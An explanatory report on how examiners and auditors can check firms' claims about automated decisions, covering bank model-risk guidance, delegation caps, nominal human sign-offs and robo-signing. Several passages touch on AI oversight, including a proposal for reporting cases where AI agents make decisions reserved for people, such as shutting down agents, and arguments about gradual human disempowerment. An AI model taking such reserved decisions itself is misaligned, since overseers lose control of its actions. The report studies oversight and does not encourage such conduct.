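# Can inspectors verify how much of a firm's decision-making is automated?

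## What inspectors are asked to check

Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms use software to make, or help staff make, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which medical bills an insurer pays or whose post a platform takes down. Several laws now depend on how much of this decision-making the software does without a person. Regulators, auditors and the public learn this mostly from the firms. In some industries, an examiner or auditor then goes in to check what the firm has said by reading files, questioning staff and looking at the systems.

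Suppose a health insurer tells its regulator that "a person reviews every denial". An inspector has to settle what nearly every word covers. "Every" is true only if the insurer's list of denials is complete. "Denial" may include claims that the insurer paid in part, or sent back for more documents and never reopened. "A person" means that somebody opened the file before the letter went out, and presumably that they had the training to judge the claim and the authority to overturn the denial. "Reviews" is the hardest to settle, because the file would show the same name and time whether the person thought about the case for ten minutes or gave a nominal sign-off, meaning approval without considering it.

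The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, staff answers alone are never enough to show that a control works. Watching reviewers work is better evidence, but it covers only the time observed, and people may work differently with an auditor in the room. When the company produces the information, such as a list of denials, the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness or test the controls over them. The standard concerns financial statements, but the same reasoning points towards checking the insurer's system logs that record who opened the file, when, for how long, and how often that reviewer overturned what the software proposed.

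### Who does the checking

Three sorts of outsider might look at those logs, and they differ in ways that affect what they can find.

| | Supervisory examination | Independent audit | After-the-fact investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A public authority that oversees the firm | A private firm | A public authority, after a complaint or visible harm |
| Under what power | Standing legal power to demand records, question staff and enter premises | A contract, under rules in law or professional standards | Subpoenas, warrants or court orders tied to a suspected breach |
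| Who pays | The authority, which often recovers the cost through fees on the industry | Usually the company under review, which usually also picks the auditor | The public |
| Who sees the result | The authority and the firm, and as a rule nobody else | The company, and often the public in the form of an opinion or report | The public, if the case ends in a complaint, settlement or judgment |

An examiner can inspect a firm without suspecting wrongdoing and can return the next year. An auditor depends on the client for access and for the next contract. An investigator has strong powers and knows roughly where to look, but arrives after the harm has happened.

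Confidentiality rules can also affect whether outsiders learn if a firm's claim held up. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, is piloting a set of examination questions about insurers' AI systems. The confidentiality rules of the state running the examination cover whatever an insurer hands over in the pilot.

### Three claims a firm can make

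A firm can claim that it uses no AI, that it uses AI but a person decides, or that machines make a stated share of its decisions.

A firm's claim that it uses no AI is the hardest to confirm, because the firm lists no systems for the inspector to sample. Even if a thousand files have human signatures, a machine may have made a decision in the files the inspector didn't check, and one such decision would disprove the claim. The firm and the inspector also have to agree on whether a scoring formula from the 1990s counts as AI.

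The common claim is that a person makes the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how AI developers use the phrase "human in the loop", argues that they offer it as reassurance with little examination of what the oversight consists of. There is evidence that human involvement can provide less oversight than it seems to. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. These clinicians were trained and knew that they were making the diagnosis, so a claims reviewer with a daily quota is unlikely to do better.

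*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes testing the people who approve AI proposals by slipping in deliberately flawed ones and counting how many they override. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. The paper acknowledges that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people who suspect a test behave differently. No AI company has yet published such a test of its human reviewers.

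Stated shares are rarer, and the most striking current ones come from AI companies describing their own research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI instead reports 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for each human workday. Neither figure can be converted into the other. Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company discloses voluntarily, sporadically and by its own metrics.

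The 26% also depends heavily on the meaning of "leads", which Anthropic uses for work in which AI agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. A strict count would put the automated share of those decisions at zero if people really do approve every output, but it could be the full 26% if the approvals are nominal.

### One loan application, handled three ways

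A strict count needs fixed terms, and the usual ones are supported, augmented and automated. Take an application for a $12,000 car loan.

In a supported decision, the software fetches the credit file, calculates that repayments on all the applicant's debts would take 38% of income, and shows both to the loan officer. It makes no recommendation, and the officer decides. In an augmented decision, the software also recommends declining the application because the applicant scores 590 and the lender's minimum is 620. The officer can follow or reject the recommendation. In an automated decision, the software declines the application and sends the letter, and no officer sees the case.

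The NAIC's examination questions use the same division. The insurance trade publication Coverager points out that one system in a claims workflow may perform more than one of these functions, so a single label for the product is misleading. The same problem arises in lending, where a lender might automatically approve applicants who score above 700, automatically decline those below 560, and send everyone in between to an officer with a recommendation. One piece of software handles all three groups, but "augmented" describes only how it handles the middle one.

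Terms such as "human in the loop" cause similar trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the standard terms: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only a person in the loop decides the car loan. If the lender's staff are on or over the loop, the applications they never touch are automated decisions, however attentive the staff are.

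If an officer accepts every recommended decline within four seconds, the paperwork still shows an augmented decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which distinguishes the legal meanings of human involvement, holds that having to click "approve" on each case does not make someone an overseer if they exercise no judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for real oversight that an inspector could look for in a firm's files: training that includes cases where the machine is known to be wrong, no career penalty for overriding it while working under a throughput target, and the system's confidence and limits shown on the screen at the moment of decision.

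### Correctness and completeness

A firm's declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something it states is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves something out. Accountants have long distinguished correctness from completeness because a test for one does not work for the other.

*Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), uses a company's debts to its suppliers to explain what it calls the direction of testing. An auditor who suspects that the company overstates those debts can test the ones in its books. An auditor who suspects that it understates them has to start from other evidence, such as later payments, unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements, because the missing debts aren't in the books. Auditors test stock counts in both directions. In the audit guidance reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and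 Assurance Standards and Guidance*, the auditor traces some items from the count records to the warehouse and others from the warehouse to the records. Textbooks call the second a "floor to sheet" test, and McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International* describes it as primarily a test of completeness and accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's list holds 10,000 denials, and the examiner draws 100 at random and finds a genuine human review behind each. That is decent evidence that the list is correct, because if 3% of the listed denials had lacked a review, a random draw of 100 would have missed all of them less than 5% of the time. Now suppose the software also cut the payment on another 1,500 claims, which the insurer's system filed as "adjustments". The examiner would not find these even by reading all 10,000 files, because the list is the sampling frame, the set of cases from which an examiner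 draws the files to check, and the adjustments are not on it. To find them, the examiner has to start from letters that patients received or bills that the insurer paid short, and trace each one back to the list.

Undisclosed automation is a completeness problem because the firm's list of automated decisions leaves out some that a machine made. The firm either reports these decisions as human or does not report them at all. A decision reported as human still appears on one of the firm's lists, so an examiner who samples it may notice that nobody opened the file. Examiners can find unreported decisions only through evidence from outside those lists.

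### Limits on how much a firm may delegate

All this becomes harder if the law sets a numerical limit. A delegation cap is a legal limit on the share, number or kind of decisions that a firm may hand to AI. Under the simplest cap, a regulator picks a class of decisions and requires A / N to stay at or below a ceiling, where A is the number of automated decisions in that class and N is the total.

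Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, its software makes 6,000 of them without human involvement, and the ceiling on automated decisions is 50%. The lender could hire more loan officers, but it also has two cheaper options. It can relabel decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on 1,500 of the automated cases and reporting them as augmented. Or it can pad the total by counting 2,500 trivial human actions, such as agreeing to move a payment date, as loan decisions.

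| | Automated | All decisions | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| After relabelling | 4,500 | 10,000 | 45% |
| After padding | 6,000 | 12,500 | 48% |
| After both | 4,500 | 12,500 | 36% |

The lender treats applicants the same way in every row. The automated count in the fraction is likely to be too low, so the inspector must start with the automated decisions the lender actually makes and check that the records count them. The total is likely to be too high, so the inspector must also start with the records and check that each listed item was a loan decision. A firm that wants to impress investors with its use of AI would instead have reason to overstate the automated count and understate the total.

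Choosing what to count as one decision is also difficult, and gets harder as AI use grows. Pistillo and colleagues argue that any ratio between human and AI activity will from now on be too inflated to mean much. Their example is OpenAI's computer-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Measured by volume, the human share of that project is close to zero, even if people made every important decision.

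If a rule caps the kinds of decision a firm may automate, inspectors don't need to measure the fraction that is automated. Firms can't use padding to evade a rule that only a person may decline a loan, though relabelling still works. Apollo Research's proposal leans this way. It asks the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US federal body, to write a reporting standard ("super intelligence" is the term federal agencies have used since autumn 2026 for what they used to call artificial intelligence). AI companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as those about large training runs or shutting down AI agents, and report any case in which an agent made one anyway. The standard would only require disclosure, but a legislature could turn such a list into a limit.

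### Who has proposed limits, and what the law has

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest case for limiting delegation in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People keep some control over institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and some because institutions need human work to function. They argue that both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. Losses in the economy, culture and politics then reinforce one another until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible, even without a sudden takeover. The paper calls for governance to address this gradual loss, and a delegation cap would be one form of such governance.

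Other sources support limits on automation for different reasons. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models what happens to people's skill at searching and diagnosing when AI does that work for them. In the model, past a threshold, the skill stays low even after AI use falls, so a late limit may not restore it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes that governments regulate the speed of AI deployment for macroeconomic reasons, to keep job displacement from reinforcing itself. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) would prevent decisions about credit, health care, employment and criminal justice from being left entirely to machines. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested, while calling the idea deeply flawed, that developers build a "leash" into capable systems so that the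 systems ask for human approval before any important decision.

The most formal argument, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), is for a limit on pace. They consider a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down, and that gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. The firm learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator sets a ceiling for each period, revises it as evidence arrives, and threatens a penalty large enough to deter the firm from crossing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately learns. Roughly, a firm that stays below the ceiling does so because it wants the option of stopping if bad news comes, and that caution does society no harm. The proof covers technology in general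 and assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled up. To apply it to the share of decisions that a firm automates, the regulator would have to know that share, because the penalty depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that limits on autonomy in general work only if somebody enforces them and reviewers can assess the actions they are given.

No country has enacted a general delegation cap. European law instead imposes duties on individual decisions or systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads it as requiring a person within the decision process. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it requires that a human be able to override the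 system, but not that one be present. It does not limit how many decisions go through without human intervention. The closest rules to a cap are in some US states, which forbid insurers to deny certain claims by AI alone. This amounts to a limit of zero on one kind of automated decision.

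## Bank examiners and model-risk reviews

US bank examiners were checking decision-making software long before AI governance became a common topic. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which also supervises banks, issued broader guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the same guidance in 2017.

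In a model-risk review, examiners check whether a bank's models work and whether the bank keeps them under control, but they do not measure what share of the bank's decisions the models make. Even so, they have strong legal powers, start from the bank's own list of its software and test that software against real files, as an inspector of automation would have to.

### Examining a loan-scoring model

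Until April 2026, examiners worked mainly from the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) and the "Model Risk Management" booklet in the *Comptroller's Handbook*, the OCC's manual for its examiners. Suppose they are examining a national bank that, as in the earlier lending example, sorts car-loan applicants by score and sends a loan officer only those between 560 and 700.

Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Obstructing a bank examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. Insured banks must undergo a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and in good condition. If a bank hands work such as loan processing to an outside company, the Bank Service Company Act lets the federal agencies examine that work too.

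Examiners then decide what to look at. At the largest banks they work all year, in a series of reviews that each cover one subject. A Federal Reserve (2025) manual for these banks divides a review into preparation, an on-site or virtual assessment, and follow-up, and assumes one week for preparation. Last year's findings, customer complaints and the bank's own audit reports help set the scope. In the car-loan case, a sudden rise in declined applications or a change of software vendor might be enough for examiners to include the scoring model.

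Before the visit, the examiners send a request letter, which for this review would ask for the bank's model policies, model inventory, recent validation reports, internal audit reports and minutes of the committee that approves models. Under SR 11-7, the bank's inventory was to list models in use, in development and recently retired, with each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, owner and validation dates. Examiners would therefore learn a good deal about the car-loan score from its entry. They might not learn that software declines everyone below 560 with no officer involved, because the inventory lists models rather than decisions.

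SR 11-7 called for a bank's internal auditors to assess whether its model inventory was accurate and complete. Examiners could test the auditors' work, for instance by asking the car-loan department what software it used and checking whether each program was in the inventory.

A large bank may have hundreds of models or more, so examiners cannot review them all. They choose models using the bank's own risk ratings, and look for ones the bank has changed recently or validated late. A careful examiner also picks a few that the bank rates as low risk, since a bank that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to understate its models' risk.

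For each model chosen, the examiners read the validation, which is the bank's own test of whether the model works. It covers the model's design, its performance in use and how its predictions compared with what happened. If a credit scorecard predicted that 6% of borrowers scoring between 620 and 640 would default, and 11% did, the examiners would want to know who noticed and what the bank changed. They also look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, did not build it and have the standing to get it changed. The best evidence of this is a disagreement that the validators won. If the validators have never sent a model back, the examiners have reason to doubt that anyone is challenging the developers.

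Effective challenge applies to the model and reveals little about individual loans. A bank's validators could examine the scorecard thoroughly every year without anyone reviewing a single declined application.

Examiners can interview developers about how the model should work and loan officers about whether they have time to disagree with it. They then test transactions by drawing a set of applications, recalculating the scores, checking that the software applied the cut-offs correctly and reading the files that went to an officer. If the bank's logs record when the officer opened each file and when the decision followed, this test can reveal decisions that officers signed off without a real review. Examiners have also used file reviews to check whether people had read the foreclosure papers they signed.

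The bank normally supplies the list the examiners draw from, so the list has the same weakness as the inventory. An examiner who doubts the list can check it against records that the car-loan department does not control. When a lender pulls an applicant's credit report, the credit bureau keeps a record of the inquiry, and federal law generally entitles a declined applicant to a notice. Either could reveal applications missing from the bank's list.

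At the end of a review, examiners discuss their conclusions with managers and write to the bank. For a serious problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written demand that the bank fix a named deficiency. The bank responds with a plan and dates, and examiners later check whether it has done the work. If it has not, the agency can escalate to a formal order or a fine.

### The April 2026 rewrite

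On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) withdrew SR 11-7. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026-13, 2026), also withdrew the examiners' booklet and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The new text gives fewer instructions and covers less. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The 2026 definition requires the method to be "complex" and no longer mentions mathematical theories. It expressly excludes simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

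A credit score is still a model under this definition. The program that sends a decline letter to anyone scoring below 560 is harder to classify. It follows a fixed rule, but the bank probably chose 560 by statistical analysis of past defaults, which would bring the rule under the definition. If the bank declines anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year because a manager thought it prudent, the program applying that rule looks like excluded software, even though it makes automated decisions.

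The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general, as in SR 11-7, to adverse *financial* consequences. The document elsewhere lists flawed decisions and reporting errors among the results of using models, so the change may matter less than it seems. But an examiner who finds that software wrongly turns down a small group of creditworthy people, at little cost to the bank, now has a weaker basis for calling that model risk.

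The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies explained in a footnote, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers older statistical models and other kinds of AI. If the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends a decision, the guidance no longer applies, though the bank still has a general duty to manage its risks. The OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

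The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also cover a smaller bank if its models are unusually common or complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. The agencies describe this scope slightly differently. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance "generally does not apply" to models at smaller banks without significant exposure to model risk, while the OCC's bulletin states that it applies to all community banks, subject to those limitations.

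The Federal Reserve text still covers the inventory, but describes keeping one as "common industry practice." It adds that an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks. Its account of internal audit is also more general. Auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but the text no longer specifically calls for them to assess whether the inventory is complete.

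Departing from the guidance has little legal weight by itself. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC page adds the word "alone" after "guidance" in that sentence, which is closer to the legal position. In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies warn that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Much of this was already the rule, because regulations that the agencies adopted in 2021 bar them from criticising a bank merely for failing to follow guidance. Since April 2026 the model-risk guidance has itself included that limit, and an examiner who finds a gap in a model inventory has to explain what law it breaks or what danger it creates.

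### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC partly filled the gap for generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026, when it issued bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The attached framework (OCC, 2026) sets out what examiners may consider when a bank uses these systems in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. The OCC prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI", according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

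The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars." Human controls appear under both control and oversight, and cybersecurity under both control and resilience, so the table lists each once.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if the system gets something wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
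| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience |
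| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; internal audit and independent challenge; third-party and vendor risk |

The framework imposes no requirements on banks, and its language is permissive throughout. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), also a law firm's outline, reports that governance "may be supported by a complete inventory", which may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, source and degree of autonomy.

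An autonomy entry would help anyone checking how much a bank has delegated by showing which systems act alone, though not how many decisions they make. Morrison Foerster also lists items that a bank's internal AI reports may include, such as important uses, accountable owners, incidents and control exceptions, but a count of automated decisions is not among them.

Examiners may sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors they weigh: the consequences of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and where the system came from. The OCC does not prescribe a formula. Technical sophistication matters little, so a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The table summarizes the profiles and examples in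 Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts |
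| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General staff questions; internal productivity tools |

The car-loan software looks like a real-time credit decision in Tier 1 if it declines applicants by itself, or AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2 if it recommends and an officer decides. A bank whose officers approve every recommendation without reading it can get a lower tier, and possibly a lighter examination, by describing the officers as decision-makers. An examiner planning a review has to check what the officers actually do before relying on the tier.

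Crowell & Moring quote the OCC framework's warning that human roles should not shrink to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop what the system proposes, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. The framework gives examiners a reason to question a reviewer who just clicks "approve", but it doesn't make the clicking a violation. Some press coverage has made this sound like a rule. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), drawing on a law firm's analysis, reported that such a person "doesn't count as real oversight".

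Examiners would need records to show that a review is nominal. Crowell & Moring suggest that approval and intervention records can help show whether oversight worked. If one officer handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, that leaves 72 seconds for each, before subtracting breaks. An examiner could compare that with the time a colleague needs to read a file properly, then check how the officer handled cases where the software made an obvious mistake. A low rate of disagreement with the software is weak evidence that a review is nominal, since the software may be good.

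The OCC also tells examiners that they may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Banks may therefore need to keep logs of what an agent did as well as a record of what they allowed it to do. By comparing the two, an examiner could find that an AI tool approved for summarising loan files had started declining applicants.

Checking a bank's model inventory and questioning its staff works only for systems that the bank knows about. According to Greenberg Traurig, many vendors now build their products on other companies' AI engines, so a bank may depend on an AI provider without knowing it. Vendors can also add AI features to a product the bank already uses, according to an article in the National Law Review. In either case, the inventory would be incomplete even if the bank was honest, and its staff could not tell examiners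 what was missing. The examiners would have to ask the vendor.

Examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework appeared. Quartz (2026) reported that in routine examinations they were paying particular attention to whether AI tools drew on data the bank had never authorised them to use.

### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are small, and the agencies also license many lenders that aren't banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, through which the agencies coordinate, released an AI framework on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC released its framework.

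Its main part is a guide for examiners, with initial scoping questions, a list of documents to request, and procedures covering governance, AI inventories and generative AI. A separate work program explains how to apply the guide. Supplements for non-bank firms cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection, and an optional worksheet helps examiners judge the risk of each AI use. The National Law Review advises firms to have their AI inventory, governance structure and risk assessments ready, along with information about their vendors and consumer protections. Firms write their own inventories and risk assessments, so examiners still have to test them.

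The framework creates no new law, and each state decides how much of it to use, but some states have issued their own guidance. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a bulletin from Connecticut's banking department confirming that it plans to review AI systems, including the role of senior managers. Michigan's regulator expects the financial firms it oversees to keep a written AI program, and encourages firms that decide against AI to have at least a policy on what staff may use. Such a policy gives an examiner something to test when a firm claims to use no AI, because staff may be using tools that managers have not approved.

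### What examiners missed at JPMorgan

Bank supervision is confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often examiners discover something that a bank left off its list. Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller, acknowledged in the speech *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024) that most changes in supervision have been invisible to the public. One of the fullest public accounts of examiners missing such an omission is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), in which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed losses of at least $6.2 billion from the bank's records and the OCC's files.

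The case shows what happens when examiners rely on a bank's own reports. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at the time. People made these trades, so the case does not concern hidden automation.

The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, ran a London portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The portfolio's face value rose from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The market nicknamed the trader behind it the "London Whale". The subcommittee found that the bank did not tell the OCC about the growth in 2011, left portfolio-specific data out of its routine reports and told examiners in January 2012 that it planned to shrink the portfolio. In February and March, as losses grew, the bank began leaving key figures on the office's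 performance out of its standard reports, and the OCC did not notice. The OCC learned how large the portfolio had become from press reports in April.

JPMorgan did disclose the change to its model for value at risk (VaR), the bank's estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its own. The bank told the OCC that a new model would soon lower the reported figure considerably. When the bank switched at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions and were still buying. The subcommittee criticised the OCC for not asking how the risk had halved overnight.

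JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. This made the market look calmer than it was and the estimated loss too low. The bank's model reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The bank returned to the old model in May.

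SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model. An examiner checking the paperwork would have found a documented model with a review, an approval and an unfinished list of improvements. Recalculating a few figures might have exposed the faulty formula, and asking why the number had halved would have taken even less work. The bank had failed to provide effective challenge of the model, and the examiners did not provide it either.

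More access would have solved only part of this. The OCC already had reports showing that the office had repeatedly breached its limits. It also knew about a gain of roughly $400 million on one credit-derivatives bet in 2011 but did not ask what kind of trading had produced it. The missing portfolio data were a different problem, because the reports that did arrive did not show how large the positions had grown. Traders at other firms noticed first because someone was moving prices in their market. A central warehouse also recorded most credit-derivative trades worldwide. Examiners who checked the bank's reports against either source could have seen that something large was missing.

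### Staff and limits on findings

*Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that financial regulators mostly oversee AI through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. It was most critical of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, because the agency's model-risk guidance was too limited and it had no power to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. An examiner can therefore question a credit union about loan software it bought but has no right to inspect the vendor.

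Staff numbers at US bank regulators have been falling. In April 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, roughly a fifth of its workforce, and that October the Federal Reserve said it would cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30%, to some 350 people, by the end of 2026. Neither figure counts examiners alone, and most Federal Reserve examiners work for its regional banks. Smaller banks can also expect less routine scrutiny. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reported that from January 2026 the OCC would drop its examination requirements for banks with less than $30 billion in assets, except for requirements set by law. The OCC also said that it would not criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validates its models.

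New rules limit what examiners can do with a problem once they find it. Since 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC published its AI framework, an MRA from the OCC or the FDIC has required either an actual violation of banking or related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring add that a possible future violation isn't enough, though the financial test can support an MRA before a loss occurs. The Federal Reserve has set out its approach separately. The OCC has also proposed a new appeals process in which a board would decide disputes over findings afresh, without deferring to the examiners, according to National Law Review's *OCC Proposes Rule to Restructure Supervisory Appeals Process* (2026).

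An OCC examiner might discover that a bank's software has been declining car-loan applicants whom the bank's records show as reviewed by an officer. If the declines were lawful and the bank's loans are performing well, the examiner may have no grounds for a matter requiring attention (MRA). Knowingly giving an examiner false records is a crime, so a bank that had arranged the deception would face a far more serious problem. But if the officers had fallen into the habit of clicking through without reviewing the applications, the examiner could raise the matter but might not be able to compel the bank to change anything.

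## Robo-signing: when examiners checked whether people had read what they signed

The loan officer who clicks through recommendations without reading them has a well-documented precedent that involved no AI. Around 2010, US mortgage companies had small groups of employees sign sworn court statements in bulk. The signers claimed to know borrowers' files that they had mostly not read. Lawyers and reporters called this robo-signing. Federal examiners then went into 14 of the companies to check whether employees had read what they signed.

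The companies were mortgage servicers, which collect payments and carry out foreclosures, often on loans that somebody else owns. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011), 19 states normally sent foreclosures through a court, and six more used both court and out-of-court procedures. In court, a servicer could ask the judge to rule without a trial. It supported the request with an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owned the loan, whether the borrower had defaulted and how much was due. The signer usually had to swear before a notary that they knew these facts personally or had examined them, and the judge often had little other evidence.

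In early 2006 about 1% of US mortgages were in foreclosure. By December 2010 the figure was 4.63%, and many servicers had not hired enough people to handle the paperwork.

### A signer's testimony

Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, represented a homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury without pay. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, wanted to foreclose on her, and GMAC Mortgage serviced the loan. Cox noticed that one GMAC employee, Jeffrey Stephan, had signed several of the documents. On 7 June 2010 he questioned Stephan under oath for about an hour and a half.

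*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) describes the process. Outside law firms drafted the affidavits and filled in the figures. Stephan's team of 14 printed them, stamped his name on them and brought him about 400 documents a day in folders. He compared the main amounts with GMAC's computer system "in general terms", and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. His staff then took the affidavit to a notary, and he never appeared before the notary himself. He believed that all of this followed company procedure.

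So Stephan's sign-off had some substance. He insisted that he checked the numbers on every affidavit, which he estimated took five to ten minutes each. His workload makes that hard to believe. The 400 documents also included deeds and mortgage assignments, but even if only a quarter were affidavits, spending five minutes on each would have taken more than eight hours. For an earlier period, when Stephan was signing about 10,000 documents a month, ABA Journal calculated that he had a minute and a half per document, assuming he worked 250 hours a month.

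A lawyer for GMAC and Fannie Mae, listening by phone, repeatedly told Stephan not to answer, on the ground that the preparation of documents for a lawsuit was privileged. Cox got much of what he wanted by asking about Stephan's usual practice instead, and by reading back Stephan's testimony from a Florida case in December 2009, when he had said that his staff did not verify the information in the affidavits. Lawyers for another borrower had put the essential facts on record six months earlier, without setting off a wider inquiry.

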